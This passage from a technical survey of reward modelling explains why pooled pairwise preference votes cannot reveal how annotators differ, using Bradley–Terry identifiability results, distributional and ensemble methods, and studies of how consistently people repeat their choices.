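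In the first row, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the second, the larger group's gap is ln(0.799/0.201), or 1.38, and the smaller group's is ln(0.003/0.997), or −5.81. The average gap is 0.75 × 1.38 − 0.25 × 5.81, or −0.42. The share for A is 0.75 × 0.799 + 0.25 × 0.003, or 0.6, the same as in the first row. A developer with unlimited votes on this one pair would therefore not know which reply has the higher average score.

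The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens out at large gaps. Someone with a gap of 5.81 against A picks it 3 times in 1,000, and someone with a gap of 10 picks it about once in 22,000. If everyone in the smaller group moved from the first gap to the second, the population's share for A would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the average gap would change by more than 1. A tiny change in the larger group's scores would restore the share exactly. Making the smaller group's preference ever stronger, and adjusting the larger group's scores to match, can therefore move the average any distance in either direction without changing the share.

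Procaccia and colleagues prove a version of this for a population of just two Bradley–Terry annotators, each equally likely to answer. For any algorithm and any error limit, there are two annotators whose average scores differ from the algorithm's output by more than that limit, even if the data match the true pair probabilities perfectly. This holds even with only two replies. If A gets 60 per cent of the votes, both annotators may have a score gap of 0.41, or one may choose A with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.201, which gives an average gap of 2.76. With two replies and equally likely annotators, the reply with most votes still has the higher average score, because when the annotators disagree, A can win most votes only if the annotator who favours it has the larger gap. The reversal in the second row of the table requires groups of different sizes.

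*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to any continuous curve linking score gaps to choices. With at least two types and two replies, no method can learn how replies rank by average score without some information about the annotators.

This is consistent with the theorem that two Bradley–Terry types are typically recoverable from comparisons among five or more items, which, as Procaccia and colleagues point out, needs enough alternatives. An investigator who recovered both types and their weights could calculate the average directly. But comparing five replies with one another takes ten pairs per prompt, and preference datasets seldom have that many. The figures from Halpern and colleagues imply about two pairs per prompt in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and at most four or five in Reddit TL;DR. Only PersonalLLM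 has enough, with about 25, and its votes come from scoring models instead of people.

### What an unknown spread does to the average

Shirali and colleagues also show which missing quantity matters most. For moderate disagreement, the pair probability is approximately

σ(m) + ½σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average score gap, V is the variance of the gap across types, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Ordinary training in effect sets V to zero. If half the population has a gap of 1.44 in favour of A and the other half a gap of 0.44 in favour of B, the average gap is 0.5, but because V is 0.88, only 60 per cent of votes go to A. A model that ignores V takes the 60 per cent at face value and estimates the gap as 0.41.

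Knowing V would allow a correction, but one share can't determine both m and V. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate V consistently without annotator information. M-estimators choose a model by minimising an average loss over the records, as most practical training methods do.

The mistake can favour replies that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The scores are as follows.

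| Summary | First third | Second third | Last third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons because the people who dislike it most get only one vote each. A model trained on the votes therefore gives it the highest score.

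The size of the error in practice depends on the population. Shirali and colleagues measured it by relabelling HH-RLHF with votes from three artificial types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous votes agreed with the true average scores on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on, which requires knowing the annotators' types, reached 93.9 per cent. This 4.3-point gain is small compared with the unlimited errors that the theorems allow. But length is an easy feature to learn, the types were equally common and their preferences were invented, so real disagreements could reduce accuracy by more or less.

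### Whether the average is the right target

Shirali and colleagues defend the average because other ways of combining scores are poorly defined. Adding a constant to all of a type's scores doesn't change its choices, so a sensible rule must give the same ranking whichever constants an analyst chooses. Suppose one type scores replies A and B at 4 and 2, and another scores them at 1 and 2. A rule that protects the worst-off type ranks replies by their lowest score, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, so it favours B. Adding 10 to both of the second type's scores changes the lowest scores to 4 and 2, and the rule then favours A. The average is half a point higher for A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages give the same ranking whichever constants are chosen, and they regard equal weights for everyone as the natural choice.

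The Bradley–Terry model measures a score gap relative to the person's own noise, so this argument doesn't show that score gaps measure how much people care. The quarter of people who choose A 3 times in 1,000 may feel very strongly, or they may read carefully and answer consistently about a preference that hardly matters to them. Even complete records of each person's answers would not show which is true.

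Using the average would have helped the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. They also point out that the standard method ranks replies in the same order as the average does if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every reply. The college example fails this condition because disagreement is concentrated on one kind of reply.

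### Distributional preference learning

Several methods try to find variety in annotator-agnostic data despite these limits. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose one called distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each reply a whole distribution of scores in place of a single number. In the simpler version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that reply a beats reply b is

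Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)).

This is the correlated probit model with every covariance set to zero. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list.

The method can detect a divisive reply because such a reply wins and loses against others in an unusual pattern. In a synthetic test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. A divisive option therefore won half its comparisons with every option below 0.8. A single score for each option cannot produce that pattern, and the method correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread.

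The spread doesn't show where the variation comes from. Identical people who tossed a coin whenever they saw a divisive option would produce the same votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count such noise as hidden context. The assumption of zero covariance can also be badly wrong. If one spelling mistake is corrected in a copy of a divisive reply, everyone may prefer the corrected copy, whichever side they are on. But if both replies have a spread of 2 and their means differ by 0.2, the formula predicts that only 53 per cent will.

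Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where they knew the combined data mixed two criteria. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain. Hidden context accounts for the rest.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

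In both versions r² is lowest for the combined data, so the method detected that a variable was missing without data on what it was. The size of the effect is much less certain. For the helpfulness comparisons, hidden context accounts for 11 per cent of the variation in one version and 37 per cent in the other, although the votes are the same. The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, as expected when the votes don't determine that shape.

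The spread was still useful for avoiding harmful replies. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. The categorical version did so 32.1 per cent of the time when replies were compared by average score, but only 13.4 per cent when they were compared by the bottom 1 per cent of their distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent with both methods, compared with 68.2 for the ordinary model. A wide spread is useful here whether it comes from two camps, two sets of instructions or careless voting, because a cautious developer may want to avoid the reply in all three cases.

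### Clustering without identities

Chidambaram and colleagues try to recover the types themselves, using expectation–maximisation. They start with several language models, one for each supposed type, and alternate between two steps. First they estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given all of that annotator's answers. Then they retrain each model, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to its type.

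The first step, sorting annotators by type, requires several answers from each annotator. Suppose two equally common types choose detailed replies with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. One vote for a detailed reply raises the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type from 50 to 67 per cent, and eight such votes out of ten raise it to 97 per cent. Without identities, the method has to treat every answer as coming from a separate annotator, so this probability never rises above 67 per cent.

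More votes can't make up for not knowing who cast them. Each round of the fitting procedure improves the fit to the votes or leaves it unchanged, but populations with the same pair table fit equally well, so the one it finds depends on where it started. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups of similar responses and acknowledge that the procedure is sensitive to the starting point. They also have to choose the number of types, and the fit to the votes can't determine that number because adding a type never makes the best possible fit worse.

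Their simulation with three personalities, described earlier, gave each artificial user one comparison, so it tests the method without linked answers. Weighted by group size, the clustering method's best-suited models were right 58.0 per cent of the time, the same as a single model trained on everyone's votes. Sorting the votes into types did not improve accuracy here, but the method might do better with other personalities, since opposite ones are the hardest case for single comparisons.

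### Matching the vote shares

Halpern and colleagues accept that the true types cannot be recovered and aim for a weaker goal, pairwise calibration. They build an ensemble, a small collection of reward models with weights that add up to 1. Given any two replies, each model always prefers one to the other. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer the first reply equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The models need not resemble real people.

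Small ensembles can come close to a perfect match. If each of k models copied the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models that is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find a perfect match, even for a single prompt whose pair probabilities are all known, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such an algorithm could also quickly check whether any population with fixed rankings fits a table, the same problem that leads to the long lists of conditions in the previous section.

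In practice, they train the models one at a time. The first learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error. They then readjust all the weights. They built ensembles of eight models for each of the four datasets in the earlier table and tested them on new prompts. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model with firm preferences, and the gains faded after about six.

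That benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem. A single model with firm preferences predicts a 100–0 vote for every pair, so its squared error on a pair that splits 60–40 is at least 0.4² = 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 predicts 60 per cent and has no error on that pair. When most prompts have only one or two pairs of replies, few loops of comparisons could expose a misfit, so one set of noisy scores can in principle match most of the shares too. The experiment shows that the ensembles improve on a single model with firm preferences, but not that explaining the data requires several points of view.

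Halpern and colleagues also found that the models in each ensemble rank replies differently, with the smallest differences on Reddit TL;DR. But very different ensembles can match the same votes, so this doesn't show that the models' differences correspond to differences between annotators.

### When matching the shares is enough

Halpern and colleagues argue that their weaker aim has advantages. Sorting annotators into groups assumes that each group's preferences stay the same across contexts, but people's preferences change with the situation, and people with the same recorded traits often disagree sharply. Very small groups also provide too little data to train on. Halpern and colleagues add that for highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than trying to mirror opinion.

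For some purposes, a developer needs only the share of people who prefer each reply. The shares measure how contested a pair is, and a developer can use them to choose between two given replies, either by following the majority or by giving each reply as often as people prefer it. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, every calibrated ensemble produces A 60 per cent of the time, no matter who the other 40 per cent are.

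With three candidate replies, calibration on pairs no longer determines how often each reply is given. As in the earlier cinema example, an ensemble with the rankings ABC and CBA matches the same pairwise shares as one with ACB and BCA. But if we draw a model at random and give its favourite reply, the first ensemble never produces B, while the second produces it half the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right shares for larger sets, and that pairwise data can't determine those shares.

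They also suggest letting a user pick the model in the ensemble that best matches their declared preference. This works only if the ensemble captures which tastes go together, and the shares don't show that. Suppose half the annotators prefer long cooking answers and half prefer long legal answers. A calibrated ensemble can then give every user who asks for long cooking answers short legal ones, even if the same annotators prefer long answers in both cases. A neural network may be less likely to learn such an ensemble, since a preference for long answers in general is a simpler rule. But it would learn that rule just as readily if the annotators who liked long cooking answers wanted short legal ones.

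## The smallest additions to the data, and what repeated questions have found

Investigators can remove most of the ambiguity in a pair table by collecting a little more than one answer per person. They can ask someone the same question again, record which answers to different questions came from the same person, ask for a favourite of three items, or let people decline to choose. The additions provide different information, and no single one removes all the ambiguity.

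### Asking the same question twice

Let p be a person's chance of choosing A over B, and let P be the average of p across the population. Two different people disagree if one picks A and the other picks B, which happens with probability 2P(1 − P). Someone who answers twice gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), provided that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. The average of this over the population is 2P − 2E[p²], where E[p²] is the average of p². The first probability exceeds the second by

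2P(1 − P) − (2P − 2E[p²]) = 2(E[p²] − P²) = 2 Var(p).

The extra disagreement between two people, compared with one person asked twice, is therefore exactly twice the variance of p.

With a 60–40 split, two strangers disagree 48 per cent of the time. If people asked twice change their answer 20 per cent of the time, the variance of p is (0.48 − 0.20)/2, or 0.14. The largest possible variance with this split is 0.24, so 58 per cent of the variation (0.14/0.24, or equivalently 1 − 0.20/0.48) is between people and the rest is noise within them.

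Two answers per person give the average and variance of p, the probability that a person chooses A, but not the rest of its distribution. Suppose half of one population chooses A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. In a second population, 20 per cent always choose A and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.5. In both populations, 60 per cent of answers are A and people repeat their first answer 60 per cent of the time. A third answer would distinguish them, because 28.8 per cent of the first population and 30 per cent of the second would choose A all three times. But an investigator would need about 13,000 people for that difference to be three standard errors.

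Saravanan and colleagues turn the formula into an estimator. Counting votes as +1 and −1, they multiply each person's two answers, average the products and subtract the square of the average single answer. In the example, the products average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the single answers average 0.2, so the result is 0.6 − 0.2² = 0.56, four times the variance of p. The estimator is slightly too low on average, because random error makes the squared term too large. With 100 single answers and a 60–40 split, the bias is about 0.01 on their scale. They also give a corrected version.

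They also calculate how many answers guarantee the right choice between correcting for minority votes, personalising and asking for more information. The rule compares the estimates with fixed thresholds. If every true value is at least 0.1 from its threshold on their scale, these numbers guarantee the right choice for all pairs with probability 95 per cent:

| Data collected for each pair | One pair | 1,000 pairs |
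|---|---|---|
| People who answer twice | 15,300 | 37,400 |
| Single answers | 61,300 | 149,700 |
| Answers that allow "neither" | 960 | 2,300 |

No preference dataset comes close to this, but the guarantee covers the worst case. In the simulation, where the true values were at least 0.13 from the thresholds, 512 single answers, at most 64 repeats and the same number of answers allowing "neither" were enough for a reliable choice. If an investigator knows P and 100 people answer twice, the standard error of the variance in the example is about 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish a variance of 0.14 from both 0 and 0.24.

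A developer with thousands of pairs doesn't need 100 repeats on each, because the formula holds for averages over pairs. She could collect three answers to each of 1,000 pairs, two from one person and one from another. Comparing how often the first person's two answers differ with how often the two people's answers differ gives the average variance of p, but not the variance for any one pair.

The main weakness of repeated questions is that people remember their answers. Suppose everyone has the same 60 per cent chance of choosing A, so the variance of p is zero. If half of them remember and repeat their first answer, only 24 per cent change their answer, and the formula gives a variance of 0.12. Half of the noise then looks like lasting disagreement. A longer delay helps people forget, but it gives their preferences time to drift, which makes lasting differences look like noise.

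Someone who always picks the reply on the left would look perfectly consistent if a repeated question kept the replies in the same order, and perfectly inconsistent if it reversed them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar language models' responses are, repeated some pairs in reverse order after a substantial delay. Each person's ratings remained highly stable, although agreement between people was low, at 0.33 to 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings of similarity may be steadier than preferences, however.

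### Linking answers to different questions

If each person answers two questions, A or B and C or D, the investigator can see whether the two preferences go together. Let p be a person's chance of choosing A over B, and q their chance of choosing C over D. The probability that someone chooses both A and C is the average of p × q across people. Subtracting the overall probability of choosing A times the overall probability of choosing C leaves the covariance of p and q.

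When 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer C to D, between 20 and 60 per cent could hold both preferences. If people's preferences are firm and 45 per cent choose both A and C, then 45 per cent hold both. If people waver, some who choose both A and C may not hold both preferences, but the covariance between the two answers is still 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09.

Noise in the answers makes tastes look less closely related than they are. The correlation between the answers here is 0.09/0.24, or 0.38. If repeated questions showed that the variances of p and q were both 0.14, the correlation between the underlying tastes would be 0.09/0.14, or 0.64. An investigator therefore needs repeated questions as well as links to measure how closely tastes are related.

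Linking each person's answers to different questions, without repeating any, still gives some evidence of lasting differences between people. A covariance of 0.09 is possible only if the product of the two variances is at least 0.0081. Since neither variance can exceed 0.24, each must be at least about 0.034. Memory of an earlier answer can't inflate this figure, because the second question is new, but a habit that affects both answers, such as choosing the longer reply, can inflate it.

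*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) used linked answers to test whether differences between people were stable. Each participant rated the emotional content of 30 randomly chosen scenarios on 17 dimensions. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings differed from those of others who rated the same scenario, then compared these differences across two random halves of the person's scenarios. The correlation between the halves was 0.66, compared with −0.02 after they shuffled the raters' identities. The differences were therefore largely systematic, although they could reflect how people use a rating scale as well as how they see the scenarios.

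With enough comparisons known to come from one person, an investigator can recover that person's preferences without data from anyone else. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if the replies' features are known, the log-odds of a person's choice in each comparison give one linear equation in the weights that person places on the features. With 20 features, 20 suitably varied comparisons would determine all the weights if the odds were known. A single answer doesn't reveal the odds, so in practice the investigator would need many more comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues consider the approach unrealistic for language models because a detailed description of replies has so many features.

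### Asking for the favourite of three

A person who names a favourite from three items still answers only once. For some models, these answers contain information that unlimited pairwise comparisons don't.

In the correlated probit model, where people's utilities for the items follow a joint normal distribution, the pair table never determines how the utilities are correlated. With three items, the model has four free parameters, but the pair table supplies only three numbers. The shares of people who name each item as their favourite of the three supply two more. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these five numbers determine the means and covariances, apart from shifts and rescalings that change no one's choices.

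The proof is easiest to follow as a picture. With three items, each person is a point in a plane, because only differences between utilities matter. Three lines, one for each pair of items, cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. People form an oval cloud, and stretching the plane until the cloud is circular changes the angles between the lines. The pair probabilities give the distance from the centre of the cloud to each line, and the shares of people in the wedges then give the angles. The distances and angles determine the shape and position of the original cloud. With more items, the investigator does this for every group of three and uses the pairs the groups share to put them all on one scale.

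Asking viewers to name their favourite film would separate the two populations described earlier, which had the same pair table but different correlations. In one, 63 per cent would name film A, and in the other 55 per cent would, so a few hundred answers would be enough.

The theorem assumes that the utilities are normally distributed. If people can hold any ranking and there are four or more items, even choices from every possible set don't determine the share of people who hold each ranking. The theorem also doesn't show whether correlations come from differences between people or from changes within a person between occasions, because each person still answers only once.

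Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from N rankings of three items, if

N ≥ C n² ε⁻² γ⁻²⁴ log(n/δ) log⁶(n/(γε)).

Here n is the number of items, C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on the share of people who hold each ranking of any three items. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rankings needed grows with n², and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. Three items have six possible rankings, so γ can't exceed 1/6 and γ⁻²⁴ is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The formula is useful for showing how the requirement grows with n, but it isn't useful for planning a study.

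The lower bound gives a more practical sense of how many rankings are needed. With 100 items whose utilities have an average variance of 1, if any pair appears in fewer than about 300 rankings, then for some populations the estimate of some covariance will be off by at least 0.0125 at least 5 per cent of the time. Each ranking covers three pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs that often takes almost half a million rankings.

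In experiments on simulated people, a probit model predicted new choices better when it was trained on people's favourites of three items instead of pairwise comparisons. When all the items had the same mean and the covariances were plus or minus one, the model predicted 50 per cent of new choices after training on pairs and 79 per cent after training on favourites of three. With randomly chosen covariances, the figures were 51 and 67 per cent.

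On real preferences the benefit was much smaller. In 16 tests on films, jokes and sushi, the probit model trained on people's favourites among three items was always more accurate than the one trained on pairs. But in 14 of the tests, its median accuracy was the same, to the nearest percentage point, as that of the simple logit model, which ignores correlations. In the other two, it was two points better on a sushi dataset and one point worse on a film dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, which leaves less for correlations to predict.

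The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, its two most valuable items. The model trained on people's favourites out of three picked sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because people who like tuna less than average tend to like sea urchin more. With that menu, more people in the test group found their favourite. The pairwise probit model picked eel and fatty tuna.

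People can also rank the three items, which gives the same information as combining their favourite of the three with their choices between pairs, according to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*.

### Three replies and the logistic model

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a similar result by Fox and colleagues (2012) for the random-coefficient logit model. If each person names a favourite from three or more replies, the distribution of people's weights on the replies' features is identifiable under three further conditions. The features must vary over a continuous range around zero, the weights must be unrelated to which replies people see, and extreme weights must be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it. Many familiar distributions, including the normal, meet the last condition. The first condition excludes yes-or-no features, such as whether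 a reply is a refusal.

Adding a third option helps because equal and opposite camps no longer average out to look indifferent. Suppose 70 per cent of people score replies A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other 30 per cent give them the opposite scores. The pairwise choice rates are the same as if 40 per cent had the larger camp's scores and 60 per cent were indifferent, but the choices among all three replies differ.

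| Favourite of the three | 70% and 30% with opposite scores | 40% with one set of scores, 60% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 55% |
| B | 12% | 25% |
| C | 27% | 21% |

Neither camp likes B best, but a third of the indifferent people pick it by chance. Only a second answer from the same people would show whether their indifference lasts.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the benefit in the simulation described earlier, in which two of the three personalities were exact opposites. The table gives the accuracy of the best-suited language model for each personality.

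| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites of two, clustered | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Favourites of three, clustered | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option raised accuracy, weighted by group size, from 58.0 to 60.4 per cent. The improvement came from the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap remained. Part of the improvement may have arisen because picking a favourite of three gives more information than choosing between two.

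### Allowing people to choose neither

Adding a "neither" option shows how many people have no preference, if those people use it. Saravanan and colleagues treat ties, refusals and an inability to compare as the same response, so the option doesn't show why a person declined to choose. It also doesn't show whether people who choose a side would choose it again.

The populations below all split 60–40 when people have to choose. The middle column gives the chance that someone repeats a forced choice.

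| Population | Same answer when asked again | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference each time, for A 60% of the time | 52% | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 52% | 80% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 60% | 80% |
| 45% always prefer A, 25% always prefer B, 30% never have a preference | 85% | 30% |
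| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 100% | 0% |

It takes both columns to tell all six populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, repeated questions and a "neither" option together determine the pair probability, the variance of p and the share of answers given without a preference.

The simulation shows the same thing. A rule that used single answers and repeats identified when to personalise, but it did not separate people who had no preference from people who wavered. A rule that used the "neither" option but no repeats identified when people had no preference, but not whether the remaining disagreement was lasting. Only a rule that used all the data reliably chose the right action.

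People differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared one and others did so in as many as 25.7 per cent of comparisons. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group as a whole. Someone who never declares a tie may have sharper tastes or may just dislike giving a noncommittal answer, so the share of ties depends on annotators' habits and instructions as well as their preferences.

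### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the repeats harder to notice. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 participants who gave at least 300.

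On the three questions where more than 99 per cent of answers agreed, people almost never changed their minds. On the other three, they chose their own more frequent answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses one patient 86 per cent of the time still gives different answers on two occasions 24 per cent of the time. The estimates below apply the repeat formula to the published averages and standard deviations, assuming 20 answers per person.

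| Split between the patients | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63–37 | 47% | 21% | 54% |
| 53–47 | 50% | 20% | 59% |
| 72–28 | 40% | 18% | 56% |

A little over half of the disagreement on these questions was therefore between people, and the rest was noise in individuals' own answers. The share between people could be too high if some participants recognised a question they had seen many times, or if the 30 people who dropped out or answered too few questions were less consistent than those who stayed. It could be too low if opinions drifted over the two weeks.

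Boerstler and colleagues also used all of each person's answers, including repeats, to estimate how highly that person valued each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar estimated values, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question. This suggests that the changes came more from difficult decisions than from carelessness.

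That matters for a proposal in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which uses a second label from the same annotator to check their effort. The proposal assumes that a fully committed annotator is usually consistent over time. If annotators were choosing between kidney patients of nearly equal priority, an employer who paid for consistency would penalise people who were thinking hard.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for chatbot replies. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. This happened in 74 per cent of comparisons where they had first called their preferred answer much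 better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, which they did in 18 per cent of the judgments in the main study. Some of the 24 changes may have been switches to a tie, so 68 per cent probably understates how often people would repeat a forced choice. The sample is also small, so the standard error of the overall figure is at least five percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Since each person judged replies to their own questions, the study can't show how much two people would have disagreed about the same pair.

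Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets in which people rated prompts or replies from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20 per cent of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts.

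The 20 per cent for PRISM included 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. One annotator scored a chatbot's answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the figures don't show how often people change their ratings of identical replies.

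In PluriHarms, the similar items were different prompts with roughly the same meaning. For three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71 per cent of people's ratings differed by no more than 15 points and 17 per cent differed by more than 30. These differences reflect wording as well as noise, and a change in ratings is not the same as a change in which of two replies someone prefers. Someone who rates two replies at 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next still prefers the first.

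In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and excluding the less consistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random error around a shared opinion. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room for their repeated ratings to differ by 15 points, which could explain part of the pattern. If so, excluding inconsistent people might mean excluding lenient ones.

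Other studies suggest that some changed answers are not noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated a set of images again six months later. The two rounds were reasonably consistent, but the annotator lowered some scores after noticing details missed the first time, such as an implausible guide dog. Stable answers may also reflect something other than preference. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributed disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another mainly to stable differences between annotators, even though such questions seem to have little to do with taste. Stable answers can also come from different readings of the task, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

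### What this implies for a 60–40 split

If 60 per cent of people choose reply A, we can interpret the other 40 per cent by measuring how often people repeat their answers.

| Same answer when asked again | Share of variance between people | People who chose B and would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0% | 40% |
| 68% | 33% | 60% |
| 80% | 58% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row uses the figure from the chatbot study, and the third is close to the results for the disputed kidney questions. If either applies, the split partly reflects stable preferences and partly reflects inconsistent answers. Most people who chose B would choose it again, so a developer who treated their votes as errors would usually be wrong. But between 25 and 40 per cent of them would switch to A if asked again, so treating every vote as a lasting preference would also lead to many mistakes.

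The repeat rate also shows whether personalising on one earlier answer would help. Showing everyone A matches a person's next choice 60 per cent of the time. Showing each person the reply they chose before matches it as often as people repeat their answers, which is 68 per cent of the time in the second row and 80 per cent in the third. With a repeat rate below 60 per cent, personalising in this way would do worse than showing everyone A.

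The two studies cover only 62 people, and one concerns kidneys. Consistency also varies widely from person to person. In the kidney study, participants chose their more frequent answer to disputed questions between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, and only 5 of the 52 answered all six repeated questions the same way every time. To interpret a split in her own data, a developer would do better to repeat a few hundred of her own comparisons than to rely on either study's figure.
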